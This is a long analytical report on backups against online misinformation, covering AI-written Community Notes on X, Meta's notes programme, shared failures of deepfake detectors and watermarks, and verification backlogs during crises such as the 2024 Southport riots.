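Most of Indicator's eight accounts probably belong to this one writer, which Miller and colleagues say runs several accounts. The two shares, 50.3% and 52%, also suggest an overlap, because they add up to more than 100% and two separate groups could not both have had them at the same time. In June, 41% of the posts with a helpful note had no helpful note by any AI, so a second AI operator on the same scale is unlikely. This inference is weakened by the dates, since the two counts are weeks apart and AI's share was climbing quickly. The writer's published code lists its accounts, so anyone with Indicator's data could check whether they overlap. Indicator described the new power as lying with "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but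 if the accounts do overlap, much of it lay with the platform's own engineers.

The effective number of writers, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the notes, depends heavily on whether one counts accounts or operators. If eight accounts split 50.3% of the notes evenly, their squared shares add up to about 0.032, so the effective number could be as high as 32. If one operator wrote 52% of the notes, that share alone contributes 0.52², or about 0.27, so the effective number can't be higher than about 3.7, even if a different person wrote each of the other notes.

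Published figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect of removing AI writers. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, and 59% had a helpful note by an AI. If every AI writer stopped and people carried on as before, between 42% and 59% of those posts would lose their notes. The Community Writer accounts for most of that loss, which is far larger than the 3% that depends on the ten busiest raters.

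If the AI notes stopped, some members who now see one and move on would write their own. Purnell found that human output held steady between September and March, at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, while AI output grew from 93 notes to about 8,000, so AI notes were not yet driving people away. But the number of people writing notes each month had mostly fallen during 2025, according to Indicator, and Purnell's data end before the AI share jumped. Human writers are the backup, and nobody has yet measured how two months of software writing half the notes has affected them.

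Both of the Community Writer's drafting models are versions of Grok, and so is at least one of the filters that check the drafts. An error that Grok is prone to might therefore pass through several stages that look like separate checks. SpaceXAI also tuned the models on what raters had found helpful before, so the writer will tend to learn any blind spots the raters share.

### What the AI writers have added

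X has a good answer to much of this, because the number of helpful notes per day was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer arrived. If one operator supplies half of that larger total, losing that operator would return X to roughly its 2025 level. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them.

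People still decide which notes appear. The Community Writer has no vote, and Miller and colleagues say it uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as any outside developer's bot. Its code is open source, so somebody else could run a copy if SpaceXAI abandoned it, although one of the drafting models is a Grok that SpaceXAI trained for the job. Open data let Nudo, Purnell and Indicator measure the concentration, and no comparable record exists for the verdicts of Meta's fact-checkers.

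In Purnell's results, raters made 18.0% of AI notes visible, against 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that got a verdict, the verdict was favourable for 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. Each visible AI note took 304 ratings and each visible human note 908, an important difference in a system short of raters. These figures measure approval, though, and raters can approve a note that is wrong. Counting only notes with a verdict may also favour AI writers, because a writer that deletes its weak notes early, as the Community Writer does, avoids many bad verdicts.

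In a more careful comparison, Li and Bakker built their own AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had it publish 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The raw result was the reverse of Purnell's, with 13.07% of the AI notes becoming visible and 18.02% of the human ones. But X offers posts to AI writers only after enough users have flagged them, so the AI notes tended to arrive later, and they collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. In the individual ratings, users on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes more favourably than the human ones, by about ten percentage points among centrists and by less towards the extremes.

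Li and Bakker's AI notes did best on subjects such as health, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Yet Purnell found that AI writers marked 39.4% of their notes as dealing with manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for human writers. Purnell thinks this reflects a natural advantage of AI at spotting altered images, but Li and Bakker's field test gives some reason to doubt that, at least for the writer they built. Relative to human writers, AI writers have moved most heavily into the kind of post where the evidence that they do better is weakest.

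The 52% may also understate AI's part in the writing, because Miller and colleagues left out the collaborative notes X has been testing. In these, a human contributor asks for a note and AI writes the first draft (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*).

### What notes take from fact-checkers

Crowd notes are a less convincing backup for fact-checkers because they use fact-checkers' work. *Can community notes replace professional fact-checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) found that notes on X cite fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Notes about claims that belong to a wider, already documented false story were especially likely to cite them.

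Most crowd notes would survive if fact-checkers disappeared. Of roughly 67,700 links in the AI notes that Purnell studied, 1,234, or under 2%, went to Snopes, the American fact-checking site. Wikipedia had three times as many. None of the ten sites that human writers cited most was a fact-checker, partly because many of their notes warn about cryptocurrency scams. Notes on organised hoaxes would suffer most. The Oversight Board shares LatamChequea's worry that cuts to fact-checkers will also hurt crowd notes, above all in countries with little independent media. One funder's withdrawal can therefore weaken both fact-checking and crowd notes.

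Notes also rarely cover the posts that fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis looked for notes on the posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found them on 3% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts that AFP had debunked but that carried no note included ones about childhood vaccines, nicotine pouches as a health aid and supposed cheating in New York's mayoral election.

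Two checkers back each other up only when they look at the same posts. In this sample, notes gave a second chance of a correction to about one in five of AFP's cases on X and one in 33 on Instagram. The low overlap also means that the two together cover more posts than either would alone, which is a reason to keep both rather than replace one with the other. The sample comes from a single bureau of one agency, and AFP may favour claims on which users rarely agree, so the percentages could differ for another fact-checker.

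Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under its American fact-checking programme, and that its notes are much newer than X's and need time. Both points may well be true. Angie Drobnic Holan of the IFCN worries that the programme will appear to correct falsehoods while the most polarising claims go without a note. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) gave her view some support in November. It reviewed a month of visible notes and found that many offered opinions or needless context, so twice as many labels need not mean twice as many fact checks.

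Meta has not published the data needed to tell whether a few accounts dominate its notes as they do X's. It told the Oversight Board that it would publish data on a par with X's, including every note and rating, but by November 2026 it offered only a page of notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis had to collect 6,519 notes day by day from the feed behind that page. The feed contains nothing about who wrote or rated them. Mündges points out that 50,000 notes from 1.4 million contributors is an average of 0.036 each, which could hide a small group of very active writers. Concentration among AI accounts is unlikely, since Meta has said that it does not plan to let them submit notes. Contributors may use AI to help them write, but a person has to submit the note.

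### The Oversight Board's opinion

Before extending notes beyond the United States, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out. The Board published its advice on 26 March 2026. It neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, and it did not judge how well the notes had worked in the United States, because Meta had given it only high-level figures, in confidence. Much of its reasoning therefore rests on research about X.

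The Board liked that notes add speech instead of removing it, and that they can give people context where professional fact-checkers are scarce. It had doubts about relying on them as the main defence against false posts that fall short of causing imminent harm, because few notes appear and those that do are often late. One study it cited found that 74% of misleading posts on X for which an accurate note had been proposed never displayed it.

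The Board's most original objection concerns the formula. Each rater has one f, so the software can represent only one line of disagreement in a country, and that may not be the important one. An expert told the Board that if contributors in some country disagree most consistently about a football star, the software will learn that division and reward notes that please both sets of fans. It would be worse if two large groups disagreed about nearly everything except their dislike of a minority. A hostile note about that minority would win approval from both, and the formula would give it a high iₙ. A group of South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that majorities get their way in Indian notes on X, though the Board was unsure how far it could generalise from this. Experts also told the Board that the software could model several divisions at once, so Meta could change this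 design choice.

The Board also worried that a large number of AI writers could make the reasoning in notes more uniform and crowd out minority views, because most AI systems learn from overlapping data. It raised this concern some weeks before the count that showed eight accounts had written half of X's visible notes.

It advised Meta to leave out, at least at first, countries in four situations:

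- a repressive human rights record, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities
- a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks
- a current crisis or a protracted conflict
- persistent obstacles to internet access

Meta should also wait where it can't handle the languages people use, and take extreme care where the divisions that lead to violence don't fit on a single scale. The Board told Meta not to launch notes shortly before or during a major election if Meta's own tests showed the safeguards were too weak. It asked to see Meta's country-selection criteria every six months.

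Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* response, last updated on 5 June 2026, that it was implementing the recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the criteria, which it said might include a risk matrix, but did not commit to leaving out any type of country. Three months later it began its test in Latin America.

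## Detection tools and watermarks: many sellers, shared failures

Fact-checkers and note-writers both need to know whether a file is synthetic, and software that checks a file in seconds could serve as a backup for either. Dozens of companies sell it, including Hive, Reality Defender, Sightengine, TruthScan, Neural Defend, Sensity AI and AI or Not. If their products failed independently, using a few of them together would catch nearly every fake. Most of the companies publish little about how their products work, so the evidence on whether the products fail independently comes mainly from researchers who ran several detectors on the same files.

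### How a detector learns, and why it goes out of date

To build a detector, a developer collects genuine and synthetic files, labels each one, and trains a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. The detector then scores each new file between 0 and 1, and most tools report anything above 0.5 as fake.

The network learns to recognize traces that generators leave in images. Many image generators enlarge a small picture into a big one, which creates faint regular patterns. Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in steps, can often recreate their own output more closely than they can recreate a photograph, and some detectors measure that difference. But Jia and colleagues point out that such traces are often specific to one generator's software. A detector trained on last year's generators may therefore find no traces in a picture from a newer one.

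*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which detectors learned what known fakes looked like and classed everything unfamiliar as real, including the output of new generators. Rival companies' detectors will therefore tend to mistake a new generator's output for real content, even if the companies have never shared any code.

A detector can also learn something irrelevant. Singh and colleagues tested theirs on 2,000 faces, half of them fake, and later found that every genuine photo they sampled had one JPEG compression setting and every fake had another, so a program could have sorted the faces perfectly by compression alone. Ordinary sharing also changes files, which can make detectors less accurate. DRCT, one of the stronger detectors in Jia and colleagues' review, is 89.6% accurate overall on one test set but only 64.3% on images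 that someone has re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen.

Researchers mostly report a detector's performance as its area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine files wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging a file changes. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Random guessing would score 50%, and a perfect detector 100%.

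AUC does not show where to set the threshold, so it should be read alongside the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that a detector wrongly judges fake. A newsroom or platform can tolerate only a small false-positive rate. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report both figures for the detector sold by their company, BitMind. On one set of real-world videos, its AUC is 82.2%, but it catches 24% of the fakes when the false-positive rate is held to 1%.

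### Seven detectors on crisis videos

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the kind of video fact-checkers most need help with. Its benchmark, RA-Bench, released in August 2026, starts from 1,830 genuine clips of subjects such as wars, disasters and political events. The researchers gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a written description, and asked them to generate what happened next. Some companies' safety filters blocked some of the requests. The finished set has 17,886 videos, 16,056 of them synthetic. The researchers removed the sound and saved every video in the same format, so that a detector couldn't separate real from synthetic videos by file type.

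The seven specialised detectors in the test had published AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6% on other collections. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% for the hardest generator to 57.3% for the easiest. In 26 of the 63 pairings of a detector with a generator, the AUC was below 50%, meaning genuine clips tended to get higher fake scores than synthetic ones. With the false-positive rate held to 5%, the seven caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the synthetic clips, depending on the generator, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

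Choosing the best detector in advance would not have helped much. Across the nine generators, two detectors each came first on four, and a third came first on the remaining one. Six of the seven detectors had published scores on a common test, but their ranking on that test correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking on RA-Bench.

Human judgment was a poor backup on the most convincing clips. Five reviewers all judged 633 of the synthetic clips to be real, and the seven detectors averaged an AUC of 47.5% on these. The detectors averaged only about 51% across the whole benchmark, so they were also failing on clips that people could spot. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, was the strongest of the ten such models in the test. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on real and fake clips, was 63.4% overall and 54.7% on the 633 clips. Chance is 50%, so Gemini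 lost most of its advantage over chance on the clips that fooled all five reviewers.

Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse when they simulated what happens to a clip as it passes through social media. The average catch rate of another group of detectors, language models fine-tuned for the task, fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

The seven specialised detectors are academic tools, and the researchers used them without modifying them. A company that keeps retraining its product on new generators should do better.

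### Five commercial services

Older evidence on commercial detectors comes from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people shared online in 2024. According to Miyachi and Uys, open-source detectors' AUC was 45–50% lower on it than on academic tests, and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy. The best commercial AUC was 90% on images and 79% on video. BitMind's newer detector slightly exceeds both figures, though its developers ran the comparison themselves.

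A more recent test, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026), ran 36 systems on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real. The systems were five companies' detectors and 31 open-source detectors and general-purpose AI models. The researchers picked images they expected to be hard, including face swaps, stills from AI videos and genuine photos with a small AI edit made on a phone. Most of the images were 256 pixels or less on the longer side.

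| Service | Fakes caught at the default threshold | Genuine images wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 3 of 21 | 97.9% |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 2 of 21 | 89.0% |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 92.3% |
| Hive | 30.4% | 0 of 21 | 90.0% |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 0 of 21 | 70.2% |

The products clearly differ, partly because of where each company sets its threshold. TruthScan and Hive rank fakes above genuine pictures about as well as Reality Defender does, but they give most of the fakes a score below 0.5, so a customer who reads only the verdict sees "real". A lower threshold would catch more of these fakes and probably flag more genuine pictures as well. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a study of political deepfakes, tested several of the most widely used commercial tools and also found large differences, with BrandWell and Deepfake Detector well behind others.

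Different products can be poor backups for each other. Hive missed 55 of the 79 fakes and Sightengine missed 59, so at least 35 got past both. Deshmukh and colleagues released the result for every image, so anyone could count the exact overlap among all five tools.

The test is too small to rank the companies with confidence. A service that flagged none of the 21 genuine images could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 16%. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a program that labelled every image fake would score 79%.

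Hive's catch rate depends heavily on the test. Earlier studies put its accuracy at 98% on a set of artworks and 100% on a sample of 200 images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026), a study from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested it on 200 pictures that people posted on X in the week after OpenAI released its GPT-Image-2 generator. Hive caught 84% of them and wrongly flagged none of 200 genuine photos. It had probably already been trained on that generator's images, because it named GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of most of the pictures it caught. On VendorBench's harder mixture it caught 30%. A fact-checker with a new clip can't tell in advance which of these figures applies.

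### What detectors have in common

Developers usually build a detector by downloading a large general-purpose vision model and training it, or a small component on top of it, to separate real images from fake ones. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the base model behind each of ten specialised image detectors. Four use a version of DINO, two that the researchers built themselves use Perception Encoder, two use ConvNeXt, one uses CLIP and one uses SigLIP. If each family counts as one supplier, the effective number of suppliers for the ten detectors is about 3.8.

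DINO and Perception Encoder both come from Meta, so one company supplied the base for at least six of the ten detectors. This dependence is milder than a fact-checker's reliance on Meta's money, because developers hold their own copies of the models, which would keep working if Meta stopped releasing new ones. The danger is that detectors built on the same base may miss the same things.

Commercial products are harder to assess because, as Singh and colleagues note, companies such as Hive and Reality Defender don't disclose their models or training data. BitMind is an exception. Its image detector combines four public models, including CLIP, DINOv3 and ConvNeXt, which are the same families that academics use. Its developers mixed them because they believe different models learn different traces.

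Many detectors of faked faces also share training data. *Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on new AI-generated videos of people talking. Twelve of the 17 were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 fakes, and 15 of the 17 had AUCs below 72%. *DeepfakeGenome* (2026) tested two detectors based on CLIP, which many researchers consider the best starting point for building detectors, on fakes from 59 generation methods. Their AUCs were 66% and 68%, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of fakes in FaceForensics++.

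Shared training data doesn't fully determine how well a detector performs, however. The two best detectors in Wu and colleagues' test, with AUCs of 81% and 77%, were also trained on FaceForensics++. Wu and colleagues suggest that the detectors' training methods made them rely less on the quirks of particular fakes.

Developers also judge their progress by the same benchmarks, which may reward the wrong skill. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a very simple classifier to a general video model not trained to spot fakes. It reached an average AUC of 88.5% on a large video benchmark, compared with 89.8% for the best specialised detector. A high score on that benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise forgery.

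*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that detectors share a weakness. It reports that one attack, which restores the original fine detail in the background of an AI-edited picture, cut the accuracy of several academic detectors and two commercial services, Hive and Sightengine, to about 55%.

### Do they miss the same fakes?

Common bases and training data matter only if they lead detectors to miss the same items. In the most thorough test of this covered here, Yu and colleagues ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. At least 18 detectors classed each of 222 fakes (37%) as real, and all 24 did so for eight of them.

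The 24 tools fall into three groups: ten specialised image detectors, six language models adapted for forensic work, and eight general-purpose AI models such as Gemini and GPT. Multiplying the miss rates within a group gives the share of fakes that would fool every member if their misses were independent.

| Group | Fakes that would fool the whole group if misses were independent | Fakes that did |
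|---|---|---|
| Ten specialised image detectors | 23 | 94 |
| Six forensic language models | 26 | 76 |
| Eight general-purpose AI models | 2 | 89 |

The general-purpose models perform best individually, with an average catch rate of 52% against 28% for the specialised detectors. But eight of them together are a far weaker safeguard than eight independent checkers would be, and this gap is wider for them than for the other detectors.

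Applied to these counts, the earlier formula for common-cause failure gives an estimate of β, the fraction of misses with a shared cause. It is about 0.2 for the specialised detectors and the forensic language models, and about 0.3 for the general-purpose models. At those values, at least a tenth of the fakes would evade every tool even if more of the same kind were added. The estimate is rough because the formula uses the same miss rate for every detector in a group.

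Some of this overlap arises because the images are hard to classify. A small edit leaves most of a genuine photograph intact. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and for 17 of the pairs, most detectors accepted both versions as genuine. In one pair, the edit removed two parked vehicles to suggest that a building's owner had cleared a fire hazard, and no detector classified both versions correctly. Estimating β this way treats a fake that is hard for every detector as a common-cause failure. That is right for a newsroom deciding whether to buy a second tool, but the estimate can't show whether a different base model would have helped.

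Yu and colleagues' sample is also limited to fakes that somebody had already documented, and 131 of the 600 came from one fact-checking site, Lead Stories.

Combining different types of tool works better than adding more of one type. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that fooled all ten specialised detectors. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) also found that, for faces, averaging the scores of two detectors with different training data raised the AUC to 94%, from 91.3% and 90% separately. But when Yu and colleagues paired a specialised detector with a general-purpose model and let either one flag a file, the catch rate typically rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 9.0.

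None of the 24 was one of the commercial detection services in the VendorBench test. Ali's study fills part of that gap by comparing Hive with three open-source detectors. It uses a correlation called φ, which is 0 when two detectors catch unrelated sets of fakes and 1 when they catch the same ones. The highest value was 0.35, between Hive and a detector that uses both SigLIP and DINO. Four of the 200 fakes got past all four detectors, compared with about one expected if their misses had been independent. That is a moderate overlap, but the evidence is a handful of images from a single generator.

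False alarms seem to overlap less than misses. The clearest figures come from detectors of AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two of them on 1.77 million web pages by human writers. They wrongly flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, but their misses on AI text were correlated, at 0.27 on one test set and 0.18 on another. The study left out a third detector because it came from the same developer as one of these two and might have shared its training data.

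In Ali's larger set of 2,000 genuine photos, at least two of the three open-source detectors wrongly flagged the same photo in 33 cases, against about 19 expected by chance. Nearly all of these cases involved the two detectors that use SigLIP, so their shared base may be the reason. These shared errors were still rare, at 1.7% of the photos.

Agreement among detectors is therefore much stronger evidence that an image is fake than that it is real. In Ali's 400-image test, with the four detectors and a watermark check, flagging a picture on any single positive result gave a false-positive rate of 28%. Requiring two positives cut this to 2%, while the share of fakes caught fell only from 98% to 91.5%. The genuine photos dated from 2004 to early 2014, and newer ones might be harder to tell from AI images. When several detectors agree that an image is real, they may all be missing the same thing.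 *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) urges people who have high confidence in a detector to think hardest about the fakes it will inevitably miss.

The software that combines detectors' verdicts can also fail by itself. Singh and colleagues built a system that merged five scores from three detectors. Three of the scores came from versions of the same detector, which prepared images in the same way, and all three dropped out together on oddly shaped images. On a one-pixel test image, only one detector still gave a score. It was 0.019, a confident "real", but the merged result was 0.9985, a confident "fake". Separately, a software fault on Apple computers gave one document scores of 1.00 and 0.02 on different runs, with no error message. The system would have avoided the failure on the one-pixel image if it had required scores from two different types of detector before giving a verdict.

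### Watermarks and who can read them

A watermark avoids the problem of unfamiliar traces because the generator deliberately adds a hidden pattern to each image as it makes it, and a matching detector looks for that pattern later. The best-known system is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it was adding SynthID to its own images, so two of the largest AI companies now use the same technology.

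Watermarks have already revealed fakes that most detectors missed. Yu and colleagues' collection includes a supposed historical photo of a baby seat fixed to the outside of a car, and a supposed aerial view of a hospital in Jamaica after a hurricane. Of the 24 detectors, 15 classed the baby seat image as real and 16 did so for the hospital image. The fact-checkers Snopes and Full Fact each reported a SynthID watermark in the image they investigated.

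OpenAI's checking tool found no watermark in any of Ali's 200 genuine photos, so a positive reading is strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated. A negative reading proves almost nothing, since the tool found the watermark in only 36 of the 200 pictures from GPT-Image-2. Most of the others appeared on X before 25 April, the first day on which Ali found any watermarks and almost a month before OpenAI's announcement. About a third of the 55 posted from that day on also had no readable watermark, but people may have made some of those earlier or altered them before posting.

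Watermark readers are much scarcer than detectors because any company can train a detector, but only those given access by the watermark's owner can look for the watermark. Google added a public SynthID check to its Gemini app in November 2025. OpenAI has its own checking page, but when Ali tested it, the page limited how many images one person could submit and offered no way for other software to use it. Ali needed an automated browser and about four days to check 400 images. A small newsroom could work at that pace, but a platform or a large fact-checking network could not use the page to screen its queue.

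Owners limit access to their watermark readers because someone with unlimited access could keep altering a fake until the reader no longer detected the watermark. These limits also leave fact-checkers dependent on the companies whose products they are checking. If Google closed its reader, or changed the watermark and stopped supporting the old one, every organisation that relied on the reader would lose that evidence at the same time, and no competitor could offer a replacement.

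Watermarks are also a weaker backup than they appear, because they cover only generators whose makers cooperate. Jia and colleagues add that signals that look independent can fail together if someone runs a file through another generator.

### Signed records and the list of trusted signers

In a provenance record, a camera, generator or editing program writes down what it did to a file and signs the entry with a secret digital key. A certificate confirms whose key it is. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that reads a record checks the certificate against a list of trusted signers, so whoever keeps the list decides which cameras and programs the software trusts.

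An incident with a Nikon camera shows how much can depend on a single signer. In September 2025 a photographer demonstrated that the Z6III, by combining exposures, would put a valid signature on a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revoking them was sensible, but it affected honest and doctored pictures alike. The result was a common-cause failure in which photographers who had signed their work in good faith also lost the benefit of the signature.

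A valid record can show where a file came from and how somebody edited it, but Jia and colleagues stress that it can't establish that the event in the picture took place. For example, a camera will sign an unedited photograph of a staged scene.

Most viewers never see an image's signed C2PA record, because it is rarely still attached when the image reaches them. Taking a screenshot removes it, and so does saving the file again in many programs. Ali found no C2PA record in any of the GPT-Image-2 pictures from X, because X removes such data when a user uploads a file. Many of the later pictures still had their SynthID watermark, so one method can partly make up for the loss of the other. But the watermark helps only people who can use the SynthID reader, and the signed record, which anyone can check, reaches the public only if the platform chooses to keep it.

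## What happens when the volume of fakes surges

Detectors and watermarks leave many of the hard cases to people, who can check only a limited number of items a day. A war or a riot can bring in several times that number within hours. But delays start to build even on ordinary days, when the checkers still have spare capacity.

### A desk that clears 40 items a day

Suppose a verification desk can clear 40 suspect items a day, and that items arrive at random and the desk takes them in order. The simplest formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time between an item's arrival and its verdict:

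W = 1 / (μ − λ)

μ is the number of items the desk can clear in a day and λ is the average number that arrive. At 36 arrivals a day, W is a quarter of a day, or 6 hours. At 39 it is 24 hours. An 8% rise in arrivals makes the wait four times as long because it cuts the desk's spare capacity from four items a day to one. The desk needs that capacity to recover whenever several items come in together.

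Suppose a war breaks out and 80 items a day arrive for three days. The desk clears 40 a day and ends the third day with 120 waiting. When arrivals fall back to 36 a day, it works off the backlog at four a day, so it needs 30 days to catch up. More than 1,000 ordinary items arrive during that month and also wait longer. A desk that could clear 44 a day would catch up in under two weeks. But the extra capacity looks like waste for most of the year, and a fact-checker that has just lost part of its income will struggle to pay for it.

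The formula also supports concentration. If two desks can each clear 40 items a day and each receive 36, the average wait is 6 hours. Merging them into one desk that works twice as fast and receives 72 cuts the wait to 3 hours, because neither half sits idle while the other has a line. But merging doesn't help with a surge that hits both desks at once. Three days of 160 arrivals a day would leave the merged desk 240 items behind, and it would still take 30 days to catch up.

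The formula is a simplification. It gives long-run averages, and a desk with 39 arrivals a day would take months to settle at a 24-hour wait. It also treats every item as new work, whereas many posts in a surge are copies that one verdict can cover. Some checks take far longer than others, and some end without a firm answer. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 Full Fact pieces, published between January 2025 and March 2026, that raised the possibility of AI involvement. Only 33 reached an unequivocal verdict that AI was involved. The others described AI involvement as very likely, likely or possible, or didn't assess it.

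The formula's most serious omission is how quickly a verdict loses its value. In the formula, a verdict after three days counts as much as one after three minutes, and every item waits until somebody checks it. Under Meta's seven-day limit, the fake Haifa video would have dropped out of the fact-checkers' queue about two days before the fighting stopped.

### Who decides what to drop

When a fact-checking desk receives more items than it can check, triage means choosing which ones go unchecked. Meta and the fact-checkers share that choice on Facebook, but it is easier to follow on X, because SpaceXAI has published the code of its AI note-writer, the Community Writer.

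X sorts the posts that users have flagged into four feeds by how strong the demand for a note is. In June 2026 the smallest feed, which requires the strongest demand, took in 428 posts a day and the largest about 24,400, according to Miller and colleagues. Demand takes time to build, so the typical post was ten hours old when it reached the smallest feed and three hours old when it reached the largest.

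The Community Writer's screening model then discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed. The remaining posts go into queues, which the software works through newest first, starting with the smallest feed.

Newest-first order suits material that goes stale. During the surge in the example, the desk would check about half of each day's arrivals promptly and leave the rest in the queue. If it eventually clears everything, the average wait is the same as in oldest-first order, but the waits vary much more, with most items getting a verdict almost at once and a minority waiting for weeks. For viral videos, quick verdicts on half of them are probably worth more than verdicts on all of them three days late.

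Miller and colleagues measured how many posts that deserve a note the filter discards. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts that got a helpful note from a human writer. After the model discarded 83% of the feed, it contained 55.8%, a loss of about a quarter. Some posts are lost because too few people see them for a note to collect the ten or so ratings it needs. The model probably also tends to discard posts that split raters along political lines, since it learns from past outcomes and those posts rarely end up with a helpful note. Automated triage is therefore most likely to miss fakes that circulate in a small community or that one political side wants to believe. Human volunteers can still catch them, because they may write a note on any post.

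### Notes that never appear

A written note joins a second queue, for ratings, and most notes never leave it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) covers the programme's first four years, to January 2025. By the end of that period, 87.7% of all notes were still waiting for a verdict and 8.3% had become visible. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one.

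The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, similarly found that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes were never published. Chopra (2025) reports in *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published* that X published 9.5% of English notes in 2023 and 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes it published rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

A shortage of raters explains only part of this. Of the notes still waiting in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. The other 46% had enough ratings to be considered but too little agreement. More raters would help the first group a lot and the second much less. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 drew 90 notes, more than any other post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, and none of them became visible.

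Notes that do appear are usually late. Mohammadi and colleagues found an average delay of 26 hours, while the Digital Democracy Institute found averages of more than 100 days in 2022 and 14 days in 2025. The two can't be measuring the same thing. The most likely explanation is that some notes become visible weeks or months after they were written, and these dominate the institute's average.

Even the shorter figure is slow compared with how quickly people see posts. One study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that notes took 15 hours on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its total audience. The same study found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note was attached. If views also fell by half, a note attached at 15 hours would prevent only about a tenth of the views the post would otherwise have had.

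People notice false posts long before notes appear. Another study in the review, of more than 2.2 million posts, found that 99.3% of the misleading ones got a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours. Most of the delay therefore comes from reaching a verdict that enough raters accept, so noticing false posts faster would save little time.

### The 2024 riots in Britain

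On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False claims spread within hours that the attacker was a Muslim, an asylum seeker or a migrant who had arrived by small boat. Anti-immigration riots followed in several towns. Amnesty International estimates that posts making these claims on X received 27 million impressions within a day.

Demos, a British think tank, later analysed posts about the attack and the riots for which an X user had drafted a note. Notes appeared on fewer than 5% of these posts and took an average of 19 hours to appear on the first day of rioting, according to The New World's *The Southport riots and Twitter's failure* (2025). Posts containing misinformation whose draft notes never appeared drew 86 million views. The real total was probably higher, because this one covers only posts that were still online nearly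 a year later. Demos concluded that the notes "failed to mitigate" the false claims behind the crisis, as quoted in Ayalew and O'Sullivan's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

The figures suggest that the surge was probably not the main problem. Nineteen hours is shorter than the 26-hour average for the programme's first four years. Full Fact's *Has the Government learned the lessons from the Southport Riots?* (2025) gives the share of notes that became visible as 4.6%, which is about half the rate for English notes in 2023 but close to the rate for early 2025. Notes on the riots therefore did at most somewhat worse than usual, and notes usually did poorly. Demos put much of the blame on the agreement rule, because raters who disagree about immigration are unlikely to agree on a correction in the middle of an anti-immigration riot. Adding more raters with the same opinions would not have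 solved this.

The riots are strong evidence that crowd notes are too slow for a fast-moving crisis, and weaker evidence that a flood of posts jams them. Demos's figures also don't show how much of the violence faster notes would have prevented. Malik's *From Southport to Epping* describes the "Fast Notes" that Demos and Full Fact propose for high-risk posts, which would not wait for the usual consensus. Full Fact's version relies on outside experts, so it would gain speed by having a few people make a decision that a crowd makes now.

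### A clearinghouse with no backup

Federal law requires American platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline, a hotline that the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC staff try to work out where the offender or victim is and pass the report to police in the United States or abroad. Much like fact-checkers, they have to recognise copies, spot AI-generated files and decide what to look at first every day, although they judge whether material is illegal rather than whether a claim is true.

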